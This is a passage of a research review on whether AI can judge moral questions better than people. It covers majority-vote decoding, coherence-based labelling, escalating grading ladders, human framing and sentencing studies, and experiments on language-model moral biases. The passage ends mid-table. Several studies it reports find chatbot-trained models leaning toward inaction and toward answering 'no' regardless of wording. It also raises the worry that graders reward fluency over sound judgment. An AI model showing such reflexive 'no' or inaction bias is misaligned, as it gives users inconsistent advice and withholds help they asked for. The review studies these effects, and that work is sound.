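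This worked because of how the researchers selected moves from the models. A trained model gives each possible next move a probability, which is roughly the share of the players it learned from who would make that move. A program that picks moves at random in those proportions will blunder about as often as the players do. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in an idealized setting, such a program can't outperform the best player it learned from. Always picking the most probable move instead works like a vote among the players, which removes blunders that only a few of them would make. For the model trained on the weakest players, this raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per position on average, but by much more in a few positions where a mistake would have sharply reduced that chance.

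A chess model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 played no better than they did. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in those games. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. They also say that their method only removes errors, and gives no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond a human expert. A moral version of this method would drop a verdict that one rater gave because she had slept badly, but keep one that most raters gave because they grew up with the same prejudice.

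Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, got a stronger result by simulating 100 experts who each knew only 20% of a set of made-up facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on what these experts wrote answered over 80% of queries correctly. Condorcet's arithmetic would rule this out for yes-or-no questions, but these queries had more possible answers. If a question has 50 possible answers, 20 experts can agree on the true one while the other 80 are spread across 49 false ones. Moral questions often have only two or three possible answers, so mistaken verdicts concentrate on the same one or two wrong answers.

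Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share their misconceptions, which makes voting unreliable. A model may still be more accurate than its sources if people write most about what they know best, as lawyers do about law, but this probably isn't true of ethics. Slaveholders had far more opportunity to publish their views on slavery than slaves did, and animals can't write about how they are treated. A model could more plausibly surpass its sources by combining what different people know. If a vet has written about what hens can feel and a philosopher about which feelings matter morally, a model that learned from both could draw a conclusion that neither had reached.

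### Revising intuitions against each other

To correct a shared bias, a judge needs something to set against the biased verdict, and the obvious candidate is everything else that people believe. Take a woman who believes that it is wrong to fire people for being ill, that depression is an illness, and that her boss did nothing wrong when he fired Tom for being depressed. These beliefs can't all be true. Suppose that, before she notices this, the chances that they are true are 90%, 90% and 60%, and that these chances are independent. The probability that all three are true is then

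0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.486

Once she sees that this combination is impossible, the remaining possibilities have a total probability of 0.514. She gets the new probability of each belief by subtracting 0.486 from the old one and dividing the result by 0.514. That gives about 81% for each of the two general beliefs and 22% for her verdict on the boss. She should change her mind about him, and she can work this out without anybody telling her the right answer.

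But the result depends on how confident she was in each belief at the start. If she likes her boss and is 90% sure that he did nothing wrong, but only 60% sure that depression is an illness, then by the same arithmetic she should conclude that it isn't one.

This is reflective equilibrium on a very small scale. A person might manage it for a handful of beliefs, while a machine could compare millions. Giubilini and Savulescu think that a machine could also prompt its user to begin the process. If she has told it to apply utilitarian principles, it might tell her that she ought to give away half her income. She could then decide to give a third, or decide that she isn't a utilitarian.

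Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested something similar on models not yet trained on human feedback. Their algorithm takes unlabelled moral claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and searches for true-or-false labels that predict each other well without contradiction. It starts with a few random labels, then proposes new ones and mostly keeps those that improve the overall fit. For all four models, the labels matched human verdicts on at least 81% of 2,024 claims from the collection used to train Delphi. Training a model on these labels worked about as well as training it on human ones. The algorithm was worse at judging which of two experiences was more pleasant, where one model improved only from 52% to 60%.

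The same researchers also checked whether the models affirmed basic human rights for 213 different groups of people. The models failed to affirm them for about 12% of statements before the procedure and about 4% after it. This is some evidence that making verdicts consistent can remove a prejudice, at least where the model has also absorbed the principle it violates. The results on everyday claims don't show that the models surpassed human judgment, because the researchers scored them against human verdicts. Coherence alone doesn't explain the models' success on those claims either, since flipping every label would create no additional contradictions. Presumably the models matched the human verdicts because they had learned from human writing which verdicts go together.

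This fits with *Can AI do philosophy?*, the follow-up essay for Forethought, where Bentham's Bulldog worries that reflection may only make wrong starting points coherent. But to become superintelligent about everything else, an AI might need intuitions that are also good enough for philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog thinks either outcome is possible.

There may be no single correct way to make beliefs fit together. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, gives the example of using pigs in medical experiments. People could extend their existing moral practices to this case in several ways, and the way they would endorse may depend on quirks of human psychology. An equally capable machine could then reach a different answer without making a mistake in its reasoning. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, expects that sufficiently advanced AIs will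 be able to reflect as humans do, and worries more about whether they will be disposed to.

### Evaluators who recognize better reasoning than their own

Bentham's Bulldog gives a 60% chance that an AI will settle moral questions correctly, without giving a timeframe. In the same essay, Bentham's Bulldog expects AIs to get closer to the right answers than humans even if they never find all of them. The essay places today's models below philosophy PhD students and above most undergraduates, and it would be surprising if developers could not eventually make them better at philosophy than the best humans. But the best human philosophers still disagree about the hardest questions, so AIs that were only somewhat better might disagree too.

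To get further, the essay proposes an "escalating ladder", based on the idea that recognizing good philosophy is easier than producing it. Many readers can tell that Derek Parfit, one of the most admired moral philosophers of the last century, was doing excellent work, though they could never have written it. Human philosophers would therefore grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether the graders like their conclusions, and developers would use the grades to improve the AIs. Once these AIs surpassed their graders, they would grade the next generation, which would grade the one after that.

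The clearest cases in which recognizing a good argument is easier than producing one are in mathematics, where a reader can check each step of a proof she would never have found. Moral arguments can't be checked this way, and a reader who admires one may be responding to its fluency, its confident tone, or her existing agreement with it. If graders at every level reward fluency, training will produce AIs that are extremely fluent but not necessarily better at moral judgment.

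Graders may also fail to give credit for points they hadn't thought of. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* compared lists of what a good analysis of a moral dilemma should mention, some written by human experts and some by AI models. On 100 dilemmas chosen to favor the experts, points found only in the models' lists outnumbered points found only in the experts' lists by 2.26 to 1. An answer graded against the experts' lists would get no credit for the points that only the models listed. That seems unfair to the models if those points are good, but someone still has to judge which are good and which are padding.

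Small risks of failure would also add up. Suppose each generation of graders has a 90% chance of picking successors whose judgment is better, not just more impressive. The chance that ten generations in a row succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Bentham's Bulldog suggests running several ladders with different AIs and trusting the conclusions they converge on. But equally skilled reasoners may not converge. Perhaps the ideal Kantian philosopher is neither better nor worse than the ideal utilitarian, and a grader who judges only skill would have no reason to prefer either. The essay's answer is that a competent enough philosopher may be able to see which moral theory is true, just as a competent enough biologist can see that the theory of evolution is true, though biologists had physical evidence, such as fossils, to settle their disagreements.

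### Borrowing methods from fields with checkable answers

Shulman said in his 80,000 Hours interview that AI could extend expert knowledge to subjects that people now leave to subjective judgment, including philosophy. He thinks progress is possible in these areas because some people are already better than others at particular kinds of forecasting.

Bentham's Bulldog describes the plan in more detail and considers it arguably the most promising. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways. One might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases and another to general principles, and they might also differ in how strongly they prefer simple theories to ones that fit the data more closely. The developers would then test the AIs on questions in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, where they could check the answers, and apply the most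 successful approach to moral questions.

This could at least expose some distortions that averaging preserves. For example, an AI that neglects the scale of a problem would forecast deaths in an epidemic badly, and correcting that habit should help it judge how much the deaths matter. But an AI could be excellent at forecasting without caring about suffering. Bentham's Bulldog admits that good reasoning about checkable questions may mostly consist of finding simple theories that fit the data, while getting ethics right may depend on starting with the right intuitions.

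Current models give some reason to doubt that skill in other areas carries over easily to moral reasoning. *MoReBench* (2025) scored the reasoning of 14 models about moral dilemmas and compared the results with their scores in mathematics, coding, general reasoning and popularity with users. The correlations were negligible, ranging from −0.245 to 0.216. Gemini 2.5 Pro, known for its results in mathematics and programming competitions, met only about 27% of the criteria for logical moral reasoning. In one case it failed to notice that chess students who rely too much on an AI tutor might stop thinking for themselves and so play worse in tournaments.

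Fourteen models is a small sample, and the scores may partly reflect how long the answers were. Smaller models often beat larger ones from the same company, perhaps because they wrote out more of their reasoning and gave the grader more to credit. Shulman's plan also requires that the habits of thought that work best where answers can be checked work best elsewhere too, which nobody has tested directly. It doesn't require that models good at mathematics are automatically good at ethics.

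Bentham's Bulldog would combine several of these methods and trust their results where they agree. Such agreement is stronger evidence the more the methods differ. If every AI learned its first moral intuitions from the same human writing, they might agree because they share its biases, just as 101 people with the same prejudice would.

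## Experiments and court records on human moral error

The usual argument for a machine judge begins with human failings such as fatigue, self-interest and inconsistency. Psychologists and legal scholars have measured several of these by checking whether verdicts change with something that should make no difference, such as the order in which people read two stories. If the verdicts change, some must be wrong, although researchers usually can't tell which.

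### Wording and order

In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the safe program would save 200 people, while the risky one had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Another group read about the same programs in terms of deaths, with 400 people dying under the safe program. In the first group, 72% chose the safe program, compared with 22% in the second, although its outcome was identical.

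Most framing effects are weaker than this. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, on whether moral judgments change when options are described by their good outcomes rather than their bad ones. When different people read the two versions, their answers differed by half a standard deviation on average, or 0.22 standard deviations after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. If ratings follow a bell curve, the corrected figure means that someone who read the favorable wording would give a higher rating than someone who read the unfavorable wording about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording had no effect.

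In six studies with 719 people, *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, found that people's ranking of two actions in a dilemma can also reverse when researchers change the task people use to express their judgment.

People's moral judgments also depend on the order in which they read cases. In the Switch version of the trolley problem, you can save five people from a runaway boxcar by flipping a switch that diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In the Push version, you can save the five only by pushing a heavy man into its path. People tend to condemn pushing the man whichever version they read first. But they tend to accept flipping the switch if they read Switch first, and to condemn it if they read Push first.

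*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers, other academics and people outside academia, even though moral philosophers have argued about these cases for decades. Among philosophers, 54% of those who read Switch first rated the two acts as equally good or bad, compared with 73% of those who read Push first. Outside academia, the figures were 53% and 68%.

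The order of the stories even seemed to change the philosophers' principles. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers who had read Switch first endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46% of those who had read Push first. The doctrine holds that killing someone as a means to a good end is worse than killing someone as a side effect. When the experimenters arranged a second pair of stories to push opinion in the same direction, the gap widened to 70% against 28%. Reflective equilibrium relies on principles to correct distorted verdicts, but here the distorted verdicts seem to have shaped the principles. This finding is less certain than the effect of order on verdicts, because it disappeared when the same two researchers ran a larger experiment.

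Schwitzgebel and Cushman designed the experiment in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) to find conditions under which expertise would reduce the effects of order and wording on moral judgment. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent about twice as long on the trolley cases, but order and wording affected their answers just as much. In a version of the disease problem, 79% of philosophers chose the risky program when the options were described in terms of deaths and 32% when they were described in terms of people saved, compared with 83% and 43% of the other participants. Order and wording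 had no less effect on philosophers who claimed expertise on these issues or said they already had a stable opinion.

Perhaps the participants weren't making a mistake. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. It could then be rational to choose differently under the two wordings. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the wording should then have the same effect whenever people read it, but its effect was smaller in the second case each participant saw.

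Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, found slight evidence of expertise when they tested five effects on moral philosophers and lay people. In one story, Carl can save five swimmers from a shark by making noises that divert it towards a fisherman. Lay people agreed more strongly that he should do it when the sentence ended with the swimmers being saved than when it ended with the fisherman being killed. The philosophers showed no significant difference. Wiegmann later conceded that a stricter statistical test would leave this result in doubt, though he would bet on it. The philosophers were still swayed by the disease wording, and their advantage over lay people across all five stories was not statistically significant.

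In a later review, *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, Horvath (2022) calls philosophers' intuitive expertise "largely a myth". But he also defends the view that philosophers argue for their verdicts on cases and don't simply rely on intuition. If so, a rating that a philosopher gives within a minute or two may be a poor guide to the quality of a verdict she has defended in print against years of criticism from colleagues. These experiments establish a baseline for fairly quick individual judgment, which is only one kind of human judgment a machine might be compared with.

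### How many verdicts a frame decides

Framing can have a real effect without making human judgment very unreliable. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, argues that what matters is the chance that a person would have given the opposite verdict if only the frame had changed. In one experiment she uses to estimate this chance, a man lies about a defect in the car he is selling, to a stranger in one version of the story and to a friend in the other. When the stranger version came first, 88% of people judged it worse to lie to a friend than to a stranger, compared with 66% when the friend version came first. Demaree-Cotton subtracts the two figures and concludes that order decided the judgment for 22% of people, and that the other 78% would have judged the same way in either order.

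Across the studies she collected, the unaffected share averaged about 80%. She is inclined to think this is high enough to justify trusting an intuition until there is a reason to doubt it. She also expects everyday judgments to be more stable, because research outside ethics finds that framing affects strongly held attitudes less than weakly held ones, and most of the moral experiments use strange dilemmas on which people have no firm opinion. Rewording a story is unlikely to change a firm judgment, such as the judgment that torturing a child is wrong.

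However, subtraction gives only the minimum number of people whose verdicts would change. Each participant in the car experiment read the stories in one order, so nobody knows what any of them would have said after reading the other. The totals would be the same if 22% had switched from "worse" to "not worse" and nobody the other way, or if 34% had switched to "not worse" and 12% to "worse", since 88 − 34 + 12 = 66. In the second case, 46% of the verdicts would have depended on the order. McDonald and colleagues also reject the 80% figure on statistical grounds. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that researchers can't accurately estimate the extent of framing effects unless they also test the same people on both versions.

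Even if Demaree-Cotton's 80% figure is right, it measures how stable people's moral judgments are, not how accurate they are. A man who believes that wives should obey their husbands will probably believe it whichever story he reads first.

### The same question a week later

People also change their verdicts when the wording and order stay the same. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart, changing only the characters' names. Participants rated whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five, from 1 ("definitely should") to 7 ("definitely should not"). On average, 49% of people gave a dilemma a different rating the second time, and 14% moved from one side of the midpoint to the other. Over half of the participants reversed themselves on at least one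 dilemma. The average reversal covered 3.6 points, which is more than wavering around the middle of the scale.

Some of these people might have found a good reason to change their minds. To check, the researchers invited the participants back for a third round, which left 241 usable responses. Those who had changed a rating between the first two rounds were more likely than others to change it again, which would be unexpected if a better argument had persuaded them. Only 16% said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and these people made less than a fifth of the changes.

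Most of the instability therefore looks like noise. Some of it may come from careless clicking, in which case people's real convictions are more stable than the study suggests. But the ratings were about as stable as answers to other moral questionnaires, so sacrificial dilemmas don't appear to be a special case. Averaging one person's judgments of the same case over several days would reduce this kind of noise too.

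### When the judge has something to gain

Batson, Kobrynowicz and colleagues (1997), in *In a Very Different Voice*, let each participant assign an attractive task and a dull one between themselves and another person. Sixteen of the 20 took the attractive task for themselves, but only one of those 16 said afterwards that this was the moral thing to do. The others knew, at least in retrospect, that they hadn't done what was right.

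In a second experiment, the researchers suggested flipping a coin. Ten of the 20 participants did so, and nine of the ten got the attractive task. If everyone had obeyed a fair coin, nine or more of the ten would get that task about 1% of the time. *Moral Hypocrisy*, a follow-up by Batson's group, reports that the result was still unfair when the coin was clearly labelled, which suggests that confusion about which side meant what was not the only cause.

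Making participants more self-aware did lead them to assign the tasks fairly, but only if they had moral standards in mind before they acted. Otherwise, self-awareness led them to adjust their standards to fit what they had done, which distorted their judgment as well as their behavior. Participants who took the better task after flipping the coin also rated their action as more moral than those who took it without flipping. This difference could have come from people who had honestly won the toss, but Batson later tested that explanation and found no support for it.

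*Hypocrites Or Maligned Cooperative Participants?* argues that Batson's set-up brings two kinds of moral norm into conflict, and that he mistook moral behavior for selfishness. When two strangers have equal claims to a pleasant task, one of them might reasonably think she is entitled to take it. This could excuse the participants who took the better task without flipping a coin, but it less easily excuses those who flipped one and ignored the result. The groups were very small, so the exact percentages mean little.

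### Judges who read the same file

Professional judges are a tougher comparison, because they have training, experience and legal rules. Researchers have tested how far judges agree by giving many of them the same file and asking each for a sentence. Partridge and Eldridge did this with 50 federal judges and 20 cases in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974), and William Austin and Thomas Williams did it in 1977 with 47 Virginia judges and five less serious cases. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein recount both studies in *Noise*.

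| Case | Lightest sentence | Heaviest sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary (Austin and Williams) | 30 days in jail and a $100 fine | 5 years in prison |
| Heroin dealing (Partridge and Eldridge) | 1 year in prison | 10 years in prison |
| Bank robbery (Partridge and Eldridge) | 5 years in prison | 18 years in prison |
| Extortion (Partridge and Eldridge) | 3 years in prison, no fine | 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine |

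In 16 of the 20 federal cases, the judges didn't even agree on whether the defendant should go to prison.

Ranges like these depend on the two most extreme judges, so they exaggerate the usual disagreement. *Noise* gives a better measure from a 1981 study in which 208 federal judges each sentenced the same 16 hypothetical defendants. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random would differ by 3.8 years on average. Some judges were harsher overall, and judges also differed in which cases they treated more harshly. Unless sentences several years apart can both be just for the same crime, most of these judges must have given wrong sentences. A bias shared by all the judges, such as excessive severity towards drug dealers, would not show up in these figures.

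Judges might take less care when reading a case summary for researchers than when deciding a real defendant's case. Records of real cases avoid this problem, but real defendants differ from one another. *Do Judges Vary in Their Treatment of Race?*, by Abrams, Bertrand and Mullainathan, addresses this by using felony cases from Cook County, Illinois, where the court assigns cases to judges at random. The gap between the incarceration rates of Black and white defendants varied from judge to judge by more than chance would explain. Since each judge receives a similar mix of cases, the correct gap should be about the same for all of them. Some judges must therefore be treating race wrongly, though the comparison doesn't show which judges are fair.

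Rules can reduce disagreement among judges. According to *Noise*, the difference in average sentence length between two typical federal judges fell from 17% to 11% after national sentencing guidelines took effect in 1987. Whether judges had guidelines to follow therefore matters when researchers compare them with language models.

### Parole decisions before and after lunch

The most famous evidence that fatigue or hunger distorts legal judgment comes from a study of Israeli parole judges, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011). Two food breaks split the judges' working day into three sessions. Within each session, the share of rulings in prisoners' favor fell gradually from about 65% to nearly zero, and it returned to about 65% after a break. The study covered more than 1,000 decisions by eight experienced judges over 50 days, according to Columbia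 Business School (2011), where Levav taught.

The decline in parole approvals during a session is evidence of distortion only if prisoners with strong and weak cases were equally likely to appear at any point in it. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in the same journal that they were not. The parole board tried to finish with one prison before each break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, usually came last. Danziger and his co-authors answered that the decline remained after they took legal representation into account.

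Glöckner (2023) raised a different problem. Favorable rulings take longer than unfavorable ones, so a sensible judge with a few minutes left before lunch will avoid starting a case that looks long, which postpones many of the likely approvals until after the break. Refusals will then cluster at the end of each session even if hunger has no effect. In Glöckner's simulation, a judge who planned ahead in this minimal way produced a decline in favorable rulings about as large as the one in the Israeli data.

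Hunger may still have had some influence, but we can't tell how much from the fall from 65% to nearly zero. The records also couldn't show whether the judges kept too many people in prison before lunch or released too many after it. The sentencing experiments are stronger evidence of judicial error because every judge in them decided the same cases.

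## Experiments on whether language models share human biases

A language model can't get hungry, but it learned from text written by people who do, so it might have copied human biases, exaggerated them, lost some or acquired new ones. Finding out which requires asking models and people the same questions, but most researchers have tested only models.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tested both. In their first study, 285 people from a representative US sample and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 22 dilemmas. Thirteen involved a conflict between the greater good and a moral rule, in situations such as whistleblowing and assisted suicide. The other nine involved a conflict between the greater good and self-interest, such as whether to save water during a drought.

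### A stronger preference for doing nothing

In the 13 dilemmas about rules, the models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that the models preferred inaction whether or not acting would have broken a rule, which suggests they weren't just being strict about rules. Cheung and colleagues found the same preference in a second study with 474 new participants (their preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, gives the number as 490) and in a third with 491 participants. The third study used everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Dolan reports that people showed no comparable bias in these dilemmas.

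A preference for inaction counts as omission bias if it persists when the situation is reversed so that doing nothing brings about the opposite outcome. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests for this bias with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, you have hit a deer with your car and badly injured it, and a friend with you knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version she will kill the deer only if you ask her to, and in the second she will kill it unless you stop her.

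| Will you have her kill it? | Will you stop her? | What happens to the deer | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Dies quickly in both versions | Consistent |
| No | Yes | Goes on suffering in both versions | Consistent |
| No | No | Suffers in the first, dies quickly in the second | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | Dies quickly in the first, suffers in the second | Action bias |

Lee and colleagues took 680 ambiguous dilemmas from an existing collection and had a language model rewrite each as a pair of versions, which gave 657 usable pairs. Another model then answered each pair in five roles, representing moral theories based on total well-being, duties, good character, caring relationships, and principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The researchers kept a pair only if one role favored the same outcome in both versions and another role favored the opposite outcome in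 both. They expected models to default to inaction most often in such contested cases. They then gave each test model the two versions separately, with no assigned role, and allowed only yes or no answers. They tested eight models in the main experiment and five more in a supplement.

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
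| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| GLM-4.6 (supplement) | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek Chat (supplement) | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (supplement) | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Grok 4.3 (supplement) | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
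| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o (supplement) | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

The first column, which Lee and colleagues call the omission bias rate, is hard to interpret without the second. A model that answered by tossing a coin would say no to both questions in 25% of pairs and yes to both in another 25%. Gemma 3 12B clearly leans towards inaction, with 55% in the first column and 1% in the second. Grok 4.3 is inconsistent in about a quarter of the pairs but doesn't lean much either way. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest omission bias rate in the main experiment, yet it was less consistent than the larger Llama and Qwen models because it leaned towards action.

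These rates also come from cases chosen to expose the bias. On average, the eight main models answered no to both questions in 30% of the chosen pairs, but in only 17% of a random sample of all usable pairs. Nobody gave the test to people, so the results can't show that models are more biased than people.

Another problem is that "no" means inaction in both versions, so a model that always answered "no" would get an omission bias rate of 100%.

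### A habit of answering no

Cheung and colleagues separated these two habits by rewording the question while leaving the physical action the same. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. You could ask a model whether to leave the call and help, or whether to stay on it rather than help. Someone who answers no to both questions has contradicted himself, which is worse than omission bias. (A person who thinks we should generally let events take their course can refuse both to order the deer's death and to prevent it.)

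In the everyday dilemmas from Reddit, people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average between the two wordings, while the gap for the four models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points. Most models leaned towards "no", although the preprint reports that GPT-4o was an exception in the second study. This lean looks like a new bias rather than an exaggerated human one. Survey researchers have long worried about the opposite habit, acquiescence, a tendency to agree with whatever the question proposes. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models instead leaned towards "no", whether "no" expressed agreement or disagreement.

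To find the cause of these biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. One had only learned to predict text. Another, called Centaur, had been trained further on about ten million answers that people gave in psychology experiments. According to Dolan, neither showed the strong biases found in the third version, which developers had trained to be a chatbot. The models' omission bias may therefore be larger than people's without being an exaggerated version of it. If models had learned the bias from human writing, it should have appeared before the chatbot training, and especially clearly in Centaur.

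Training on human approval could miss these biases because a rater who reads one sensible answer can't tell that the model would have given the opposite advice if the question had been worded differently. Maier told Dolan that developers should therefore test systematically for inconsistent answers, using methods from cognitive psychology. But the comparison covers only one family of models, so it doesn't show whether other companies' training has the same effect. It also doesn't show which of the several stages of chatbot training is responsible.

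A model's habit of answering in a certain way can also look like a moral preference. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg repeated an earlier experiment in which models decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Llama 2 7B seemed to prefer saving passengers over pedestrians, and to favor larger groups and physically fit people. They then changed the labels on the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". The model nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and almost all of its apparent preferences reversed.

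This could happen because the original experiment did not distribute the characters evenly between the two labels. If fit people survive more often under option (B), a model that tends to choose (B) will appear to favor fit people. Llama 2 7B is a small model from 2023, but minor changes to the prompt altered the preferences of every model that Oh and Demberg tested. They also report high accuracy across different prompts on cases that posed no real dilemma.

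*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these effects in newer models. When a prompt asks "Do you approve? Yes or no", the answer "yes" is a favorable verdict, a particular word, and the option printed first. Huang varied these separately by changing "approve" to "oppose", printing "no" first, and replacing the words "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families judged 20 dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. Huang tested most of the models with several amounts of reasoning before the answer, which gave 23 configurations in all.

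Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest apparent bias. With "yes" printed first, it endorsed an option 91 percentage points less often when that meant answering yes than when it meant answering no. A bias towards the word "no" accounts for 70 of those points, and a bias towards the option printed last accounts for the other 21. With "no" printed first, the two biases would partly cancel, leaving a gap of 49 points. Some of the model's answers were unusable, so these figures are less certain than most of Huang's. In the deer test, Sonnet 4.5 said no to both questions in 18% of pairs and yes to both in under 1%. That pattern could reflect a bias towards the word "no" as much as a preference for inaction.

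When GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had to answer yes or no, reversing the question made almost no difference to its verdicts. But with neutral labels instead of "yes" and "no", it leaned towards whichever verdict was affirmative, by 0.42 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible lean. It tended to agree that it approved of a course of action and, when asked separately, that it opposed the same action. Presumably a bias towards the word "no" had cancelled out this lean in the yes-or-no version. A test that only reversed the yes-or-no question would have rated Luna among the least biased models.

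Huang found at least one bias in every configuration, but some of the smaller ones are probably due to chance because there were so many comparisons.

These biases may matter less in ordinary conversation, where people rarely demand a one-word answer. When Huang let models state a decision in their own words, 97.5% of the responses clearly committed to one course of action. For a typical model, these decisions correlated at 0.87 with its ratings of the same options on a scale, and the ratings changed much less with wording than the yes-or-no answers did. But the prompts laid out both courses of action, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when somebody asks a chatbot about only one, as in "Should I leave her?"

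### Moods, pronouns and gender

Some experiments suggest that people are more helpful after smelling cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, though critics dispute this kind of evidence. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested four models for a similar effect by adding short, unrelated stories to moral questions. The stories described things like a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work, or a foul smell. On easy questions, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, the unpleasant stories lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of following the moral rule by over 30 percentage points on average.

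This figure overstates the effect of unpleasant stories because it compares an unpleasant story with no story at all, and pleasant and neutral stories also made this model less likely to follow the rule. Compared with a neutral story, the largest average drop from an unpleasant one was a little over 10 points. Most of the drop therefore came from having any irrelevant text in the prompt, which easily distracts a model with about three billion parameters. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the experiment, often showed no statistically significant shift. Unpleasant pictures, which the researchers tried on two small models, lowered the probability by less than two points.

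Still, unpleasant stories generally made the models choose worse actions and judge other people more harshly, much as the experiments on people would predict. Shaw and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned this from human writing, in which people often use a bad experience to excuse bad behavior. Qwen3 4B's written reasoning included speculation that the user might be in a bad mood and discussion of what such a person was likely to do. The model seems to have been partly predicting the user's behavior instead of judging what was right. Telling models to ignore irrelevant circumstances did not reliably help.

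In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) took 550 sentences such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard" and wrote 26 variations of each, changing only the pronoun, number, name or stated gender. Nine models then labelled all 14,850 sentences as fair or unfair. Grok 4 called sentences about "you" fair 7 percentage points less often than sentences about "I" or "we", and third-person sentences 5 points more often.

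Gender made a larger difference. Most models favored non-binary people over women, and all of them favored women over men. GPT-4o mini, for example, called a sentence fair about 10 points more often when it was about a non-binary person than when it was about a man. The paper reports much larger gaps for Grok 4 and Llama 3.1 8B, but it gives identical figures for both (19 points between non-binary people and women, and 29.5 between non-binary people and men), so one pair may be a mistake.

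Fernandes and colleagues conjecture that texts about non-binary people often discuss equality and inclusion, and that texts addressed to "you" often contain commands and warnings. If so, the models picked up these biases from human writing, but nobody has tested whether people judge the same sentences the same way. They might, because some of the sentences are odd. For example, "I, as a man, deserve a raise" sounds as if the speaker thinks he deserves it for being a man, and a human reader could reasonably call that less fair.

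### Where models show less bias

Self-interest is the most obvious human bias that a model might lack. Cheung and colleagues found the models more altruistic than people in the nine problems that set the greater good against self-interest. According to 404 Media, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to do anything. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing, such as staying in a job that you hate but that helps a lot of people.

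The two figures average about 75%, so the models were more altruistic than people overall, but the default option influenced them far more. The models also had no money of their own at stake when they recommended giving it away, whereas the participants in Batson's experiments had a dull task to avoid.

There is better evidence that size reduces omission bias. Lee and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger model from each of three families, and the larger one always had the lower rate of bias. The difference ranged from 11 percentage points for Qwen to 38 for Llama. Size may not be the only cause, since models in the same family can also differ in their training.

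Lee and colleagues also tried four ways of prompting the eight main models to think before they answered.

| Instruction | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just answer yes or no | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
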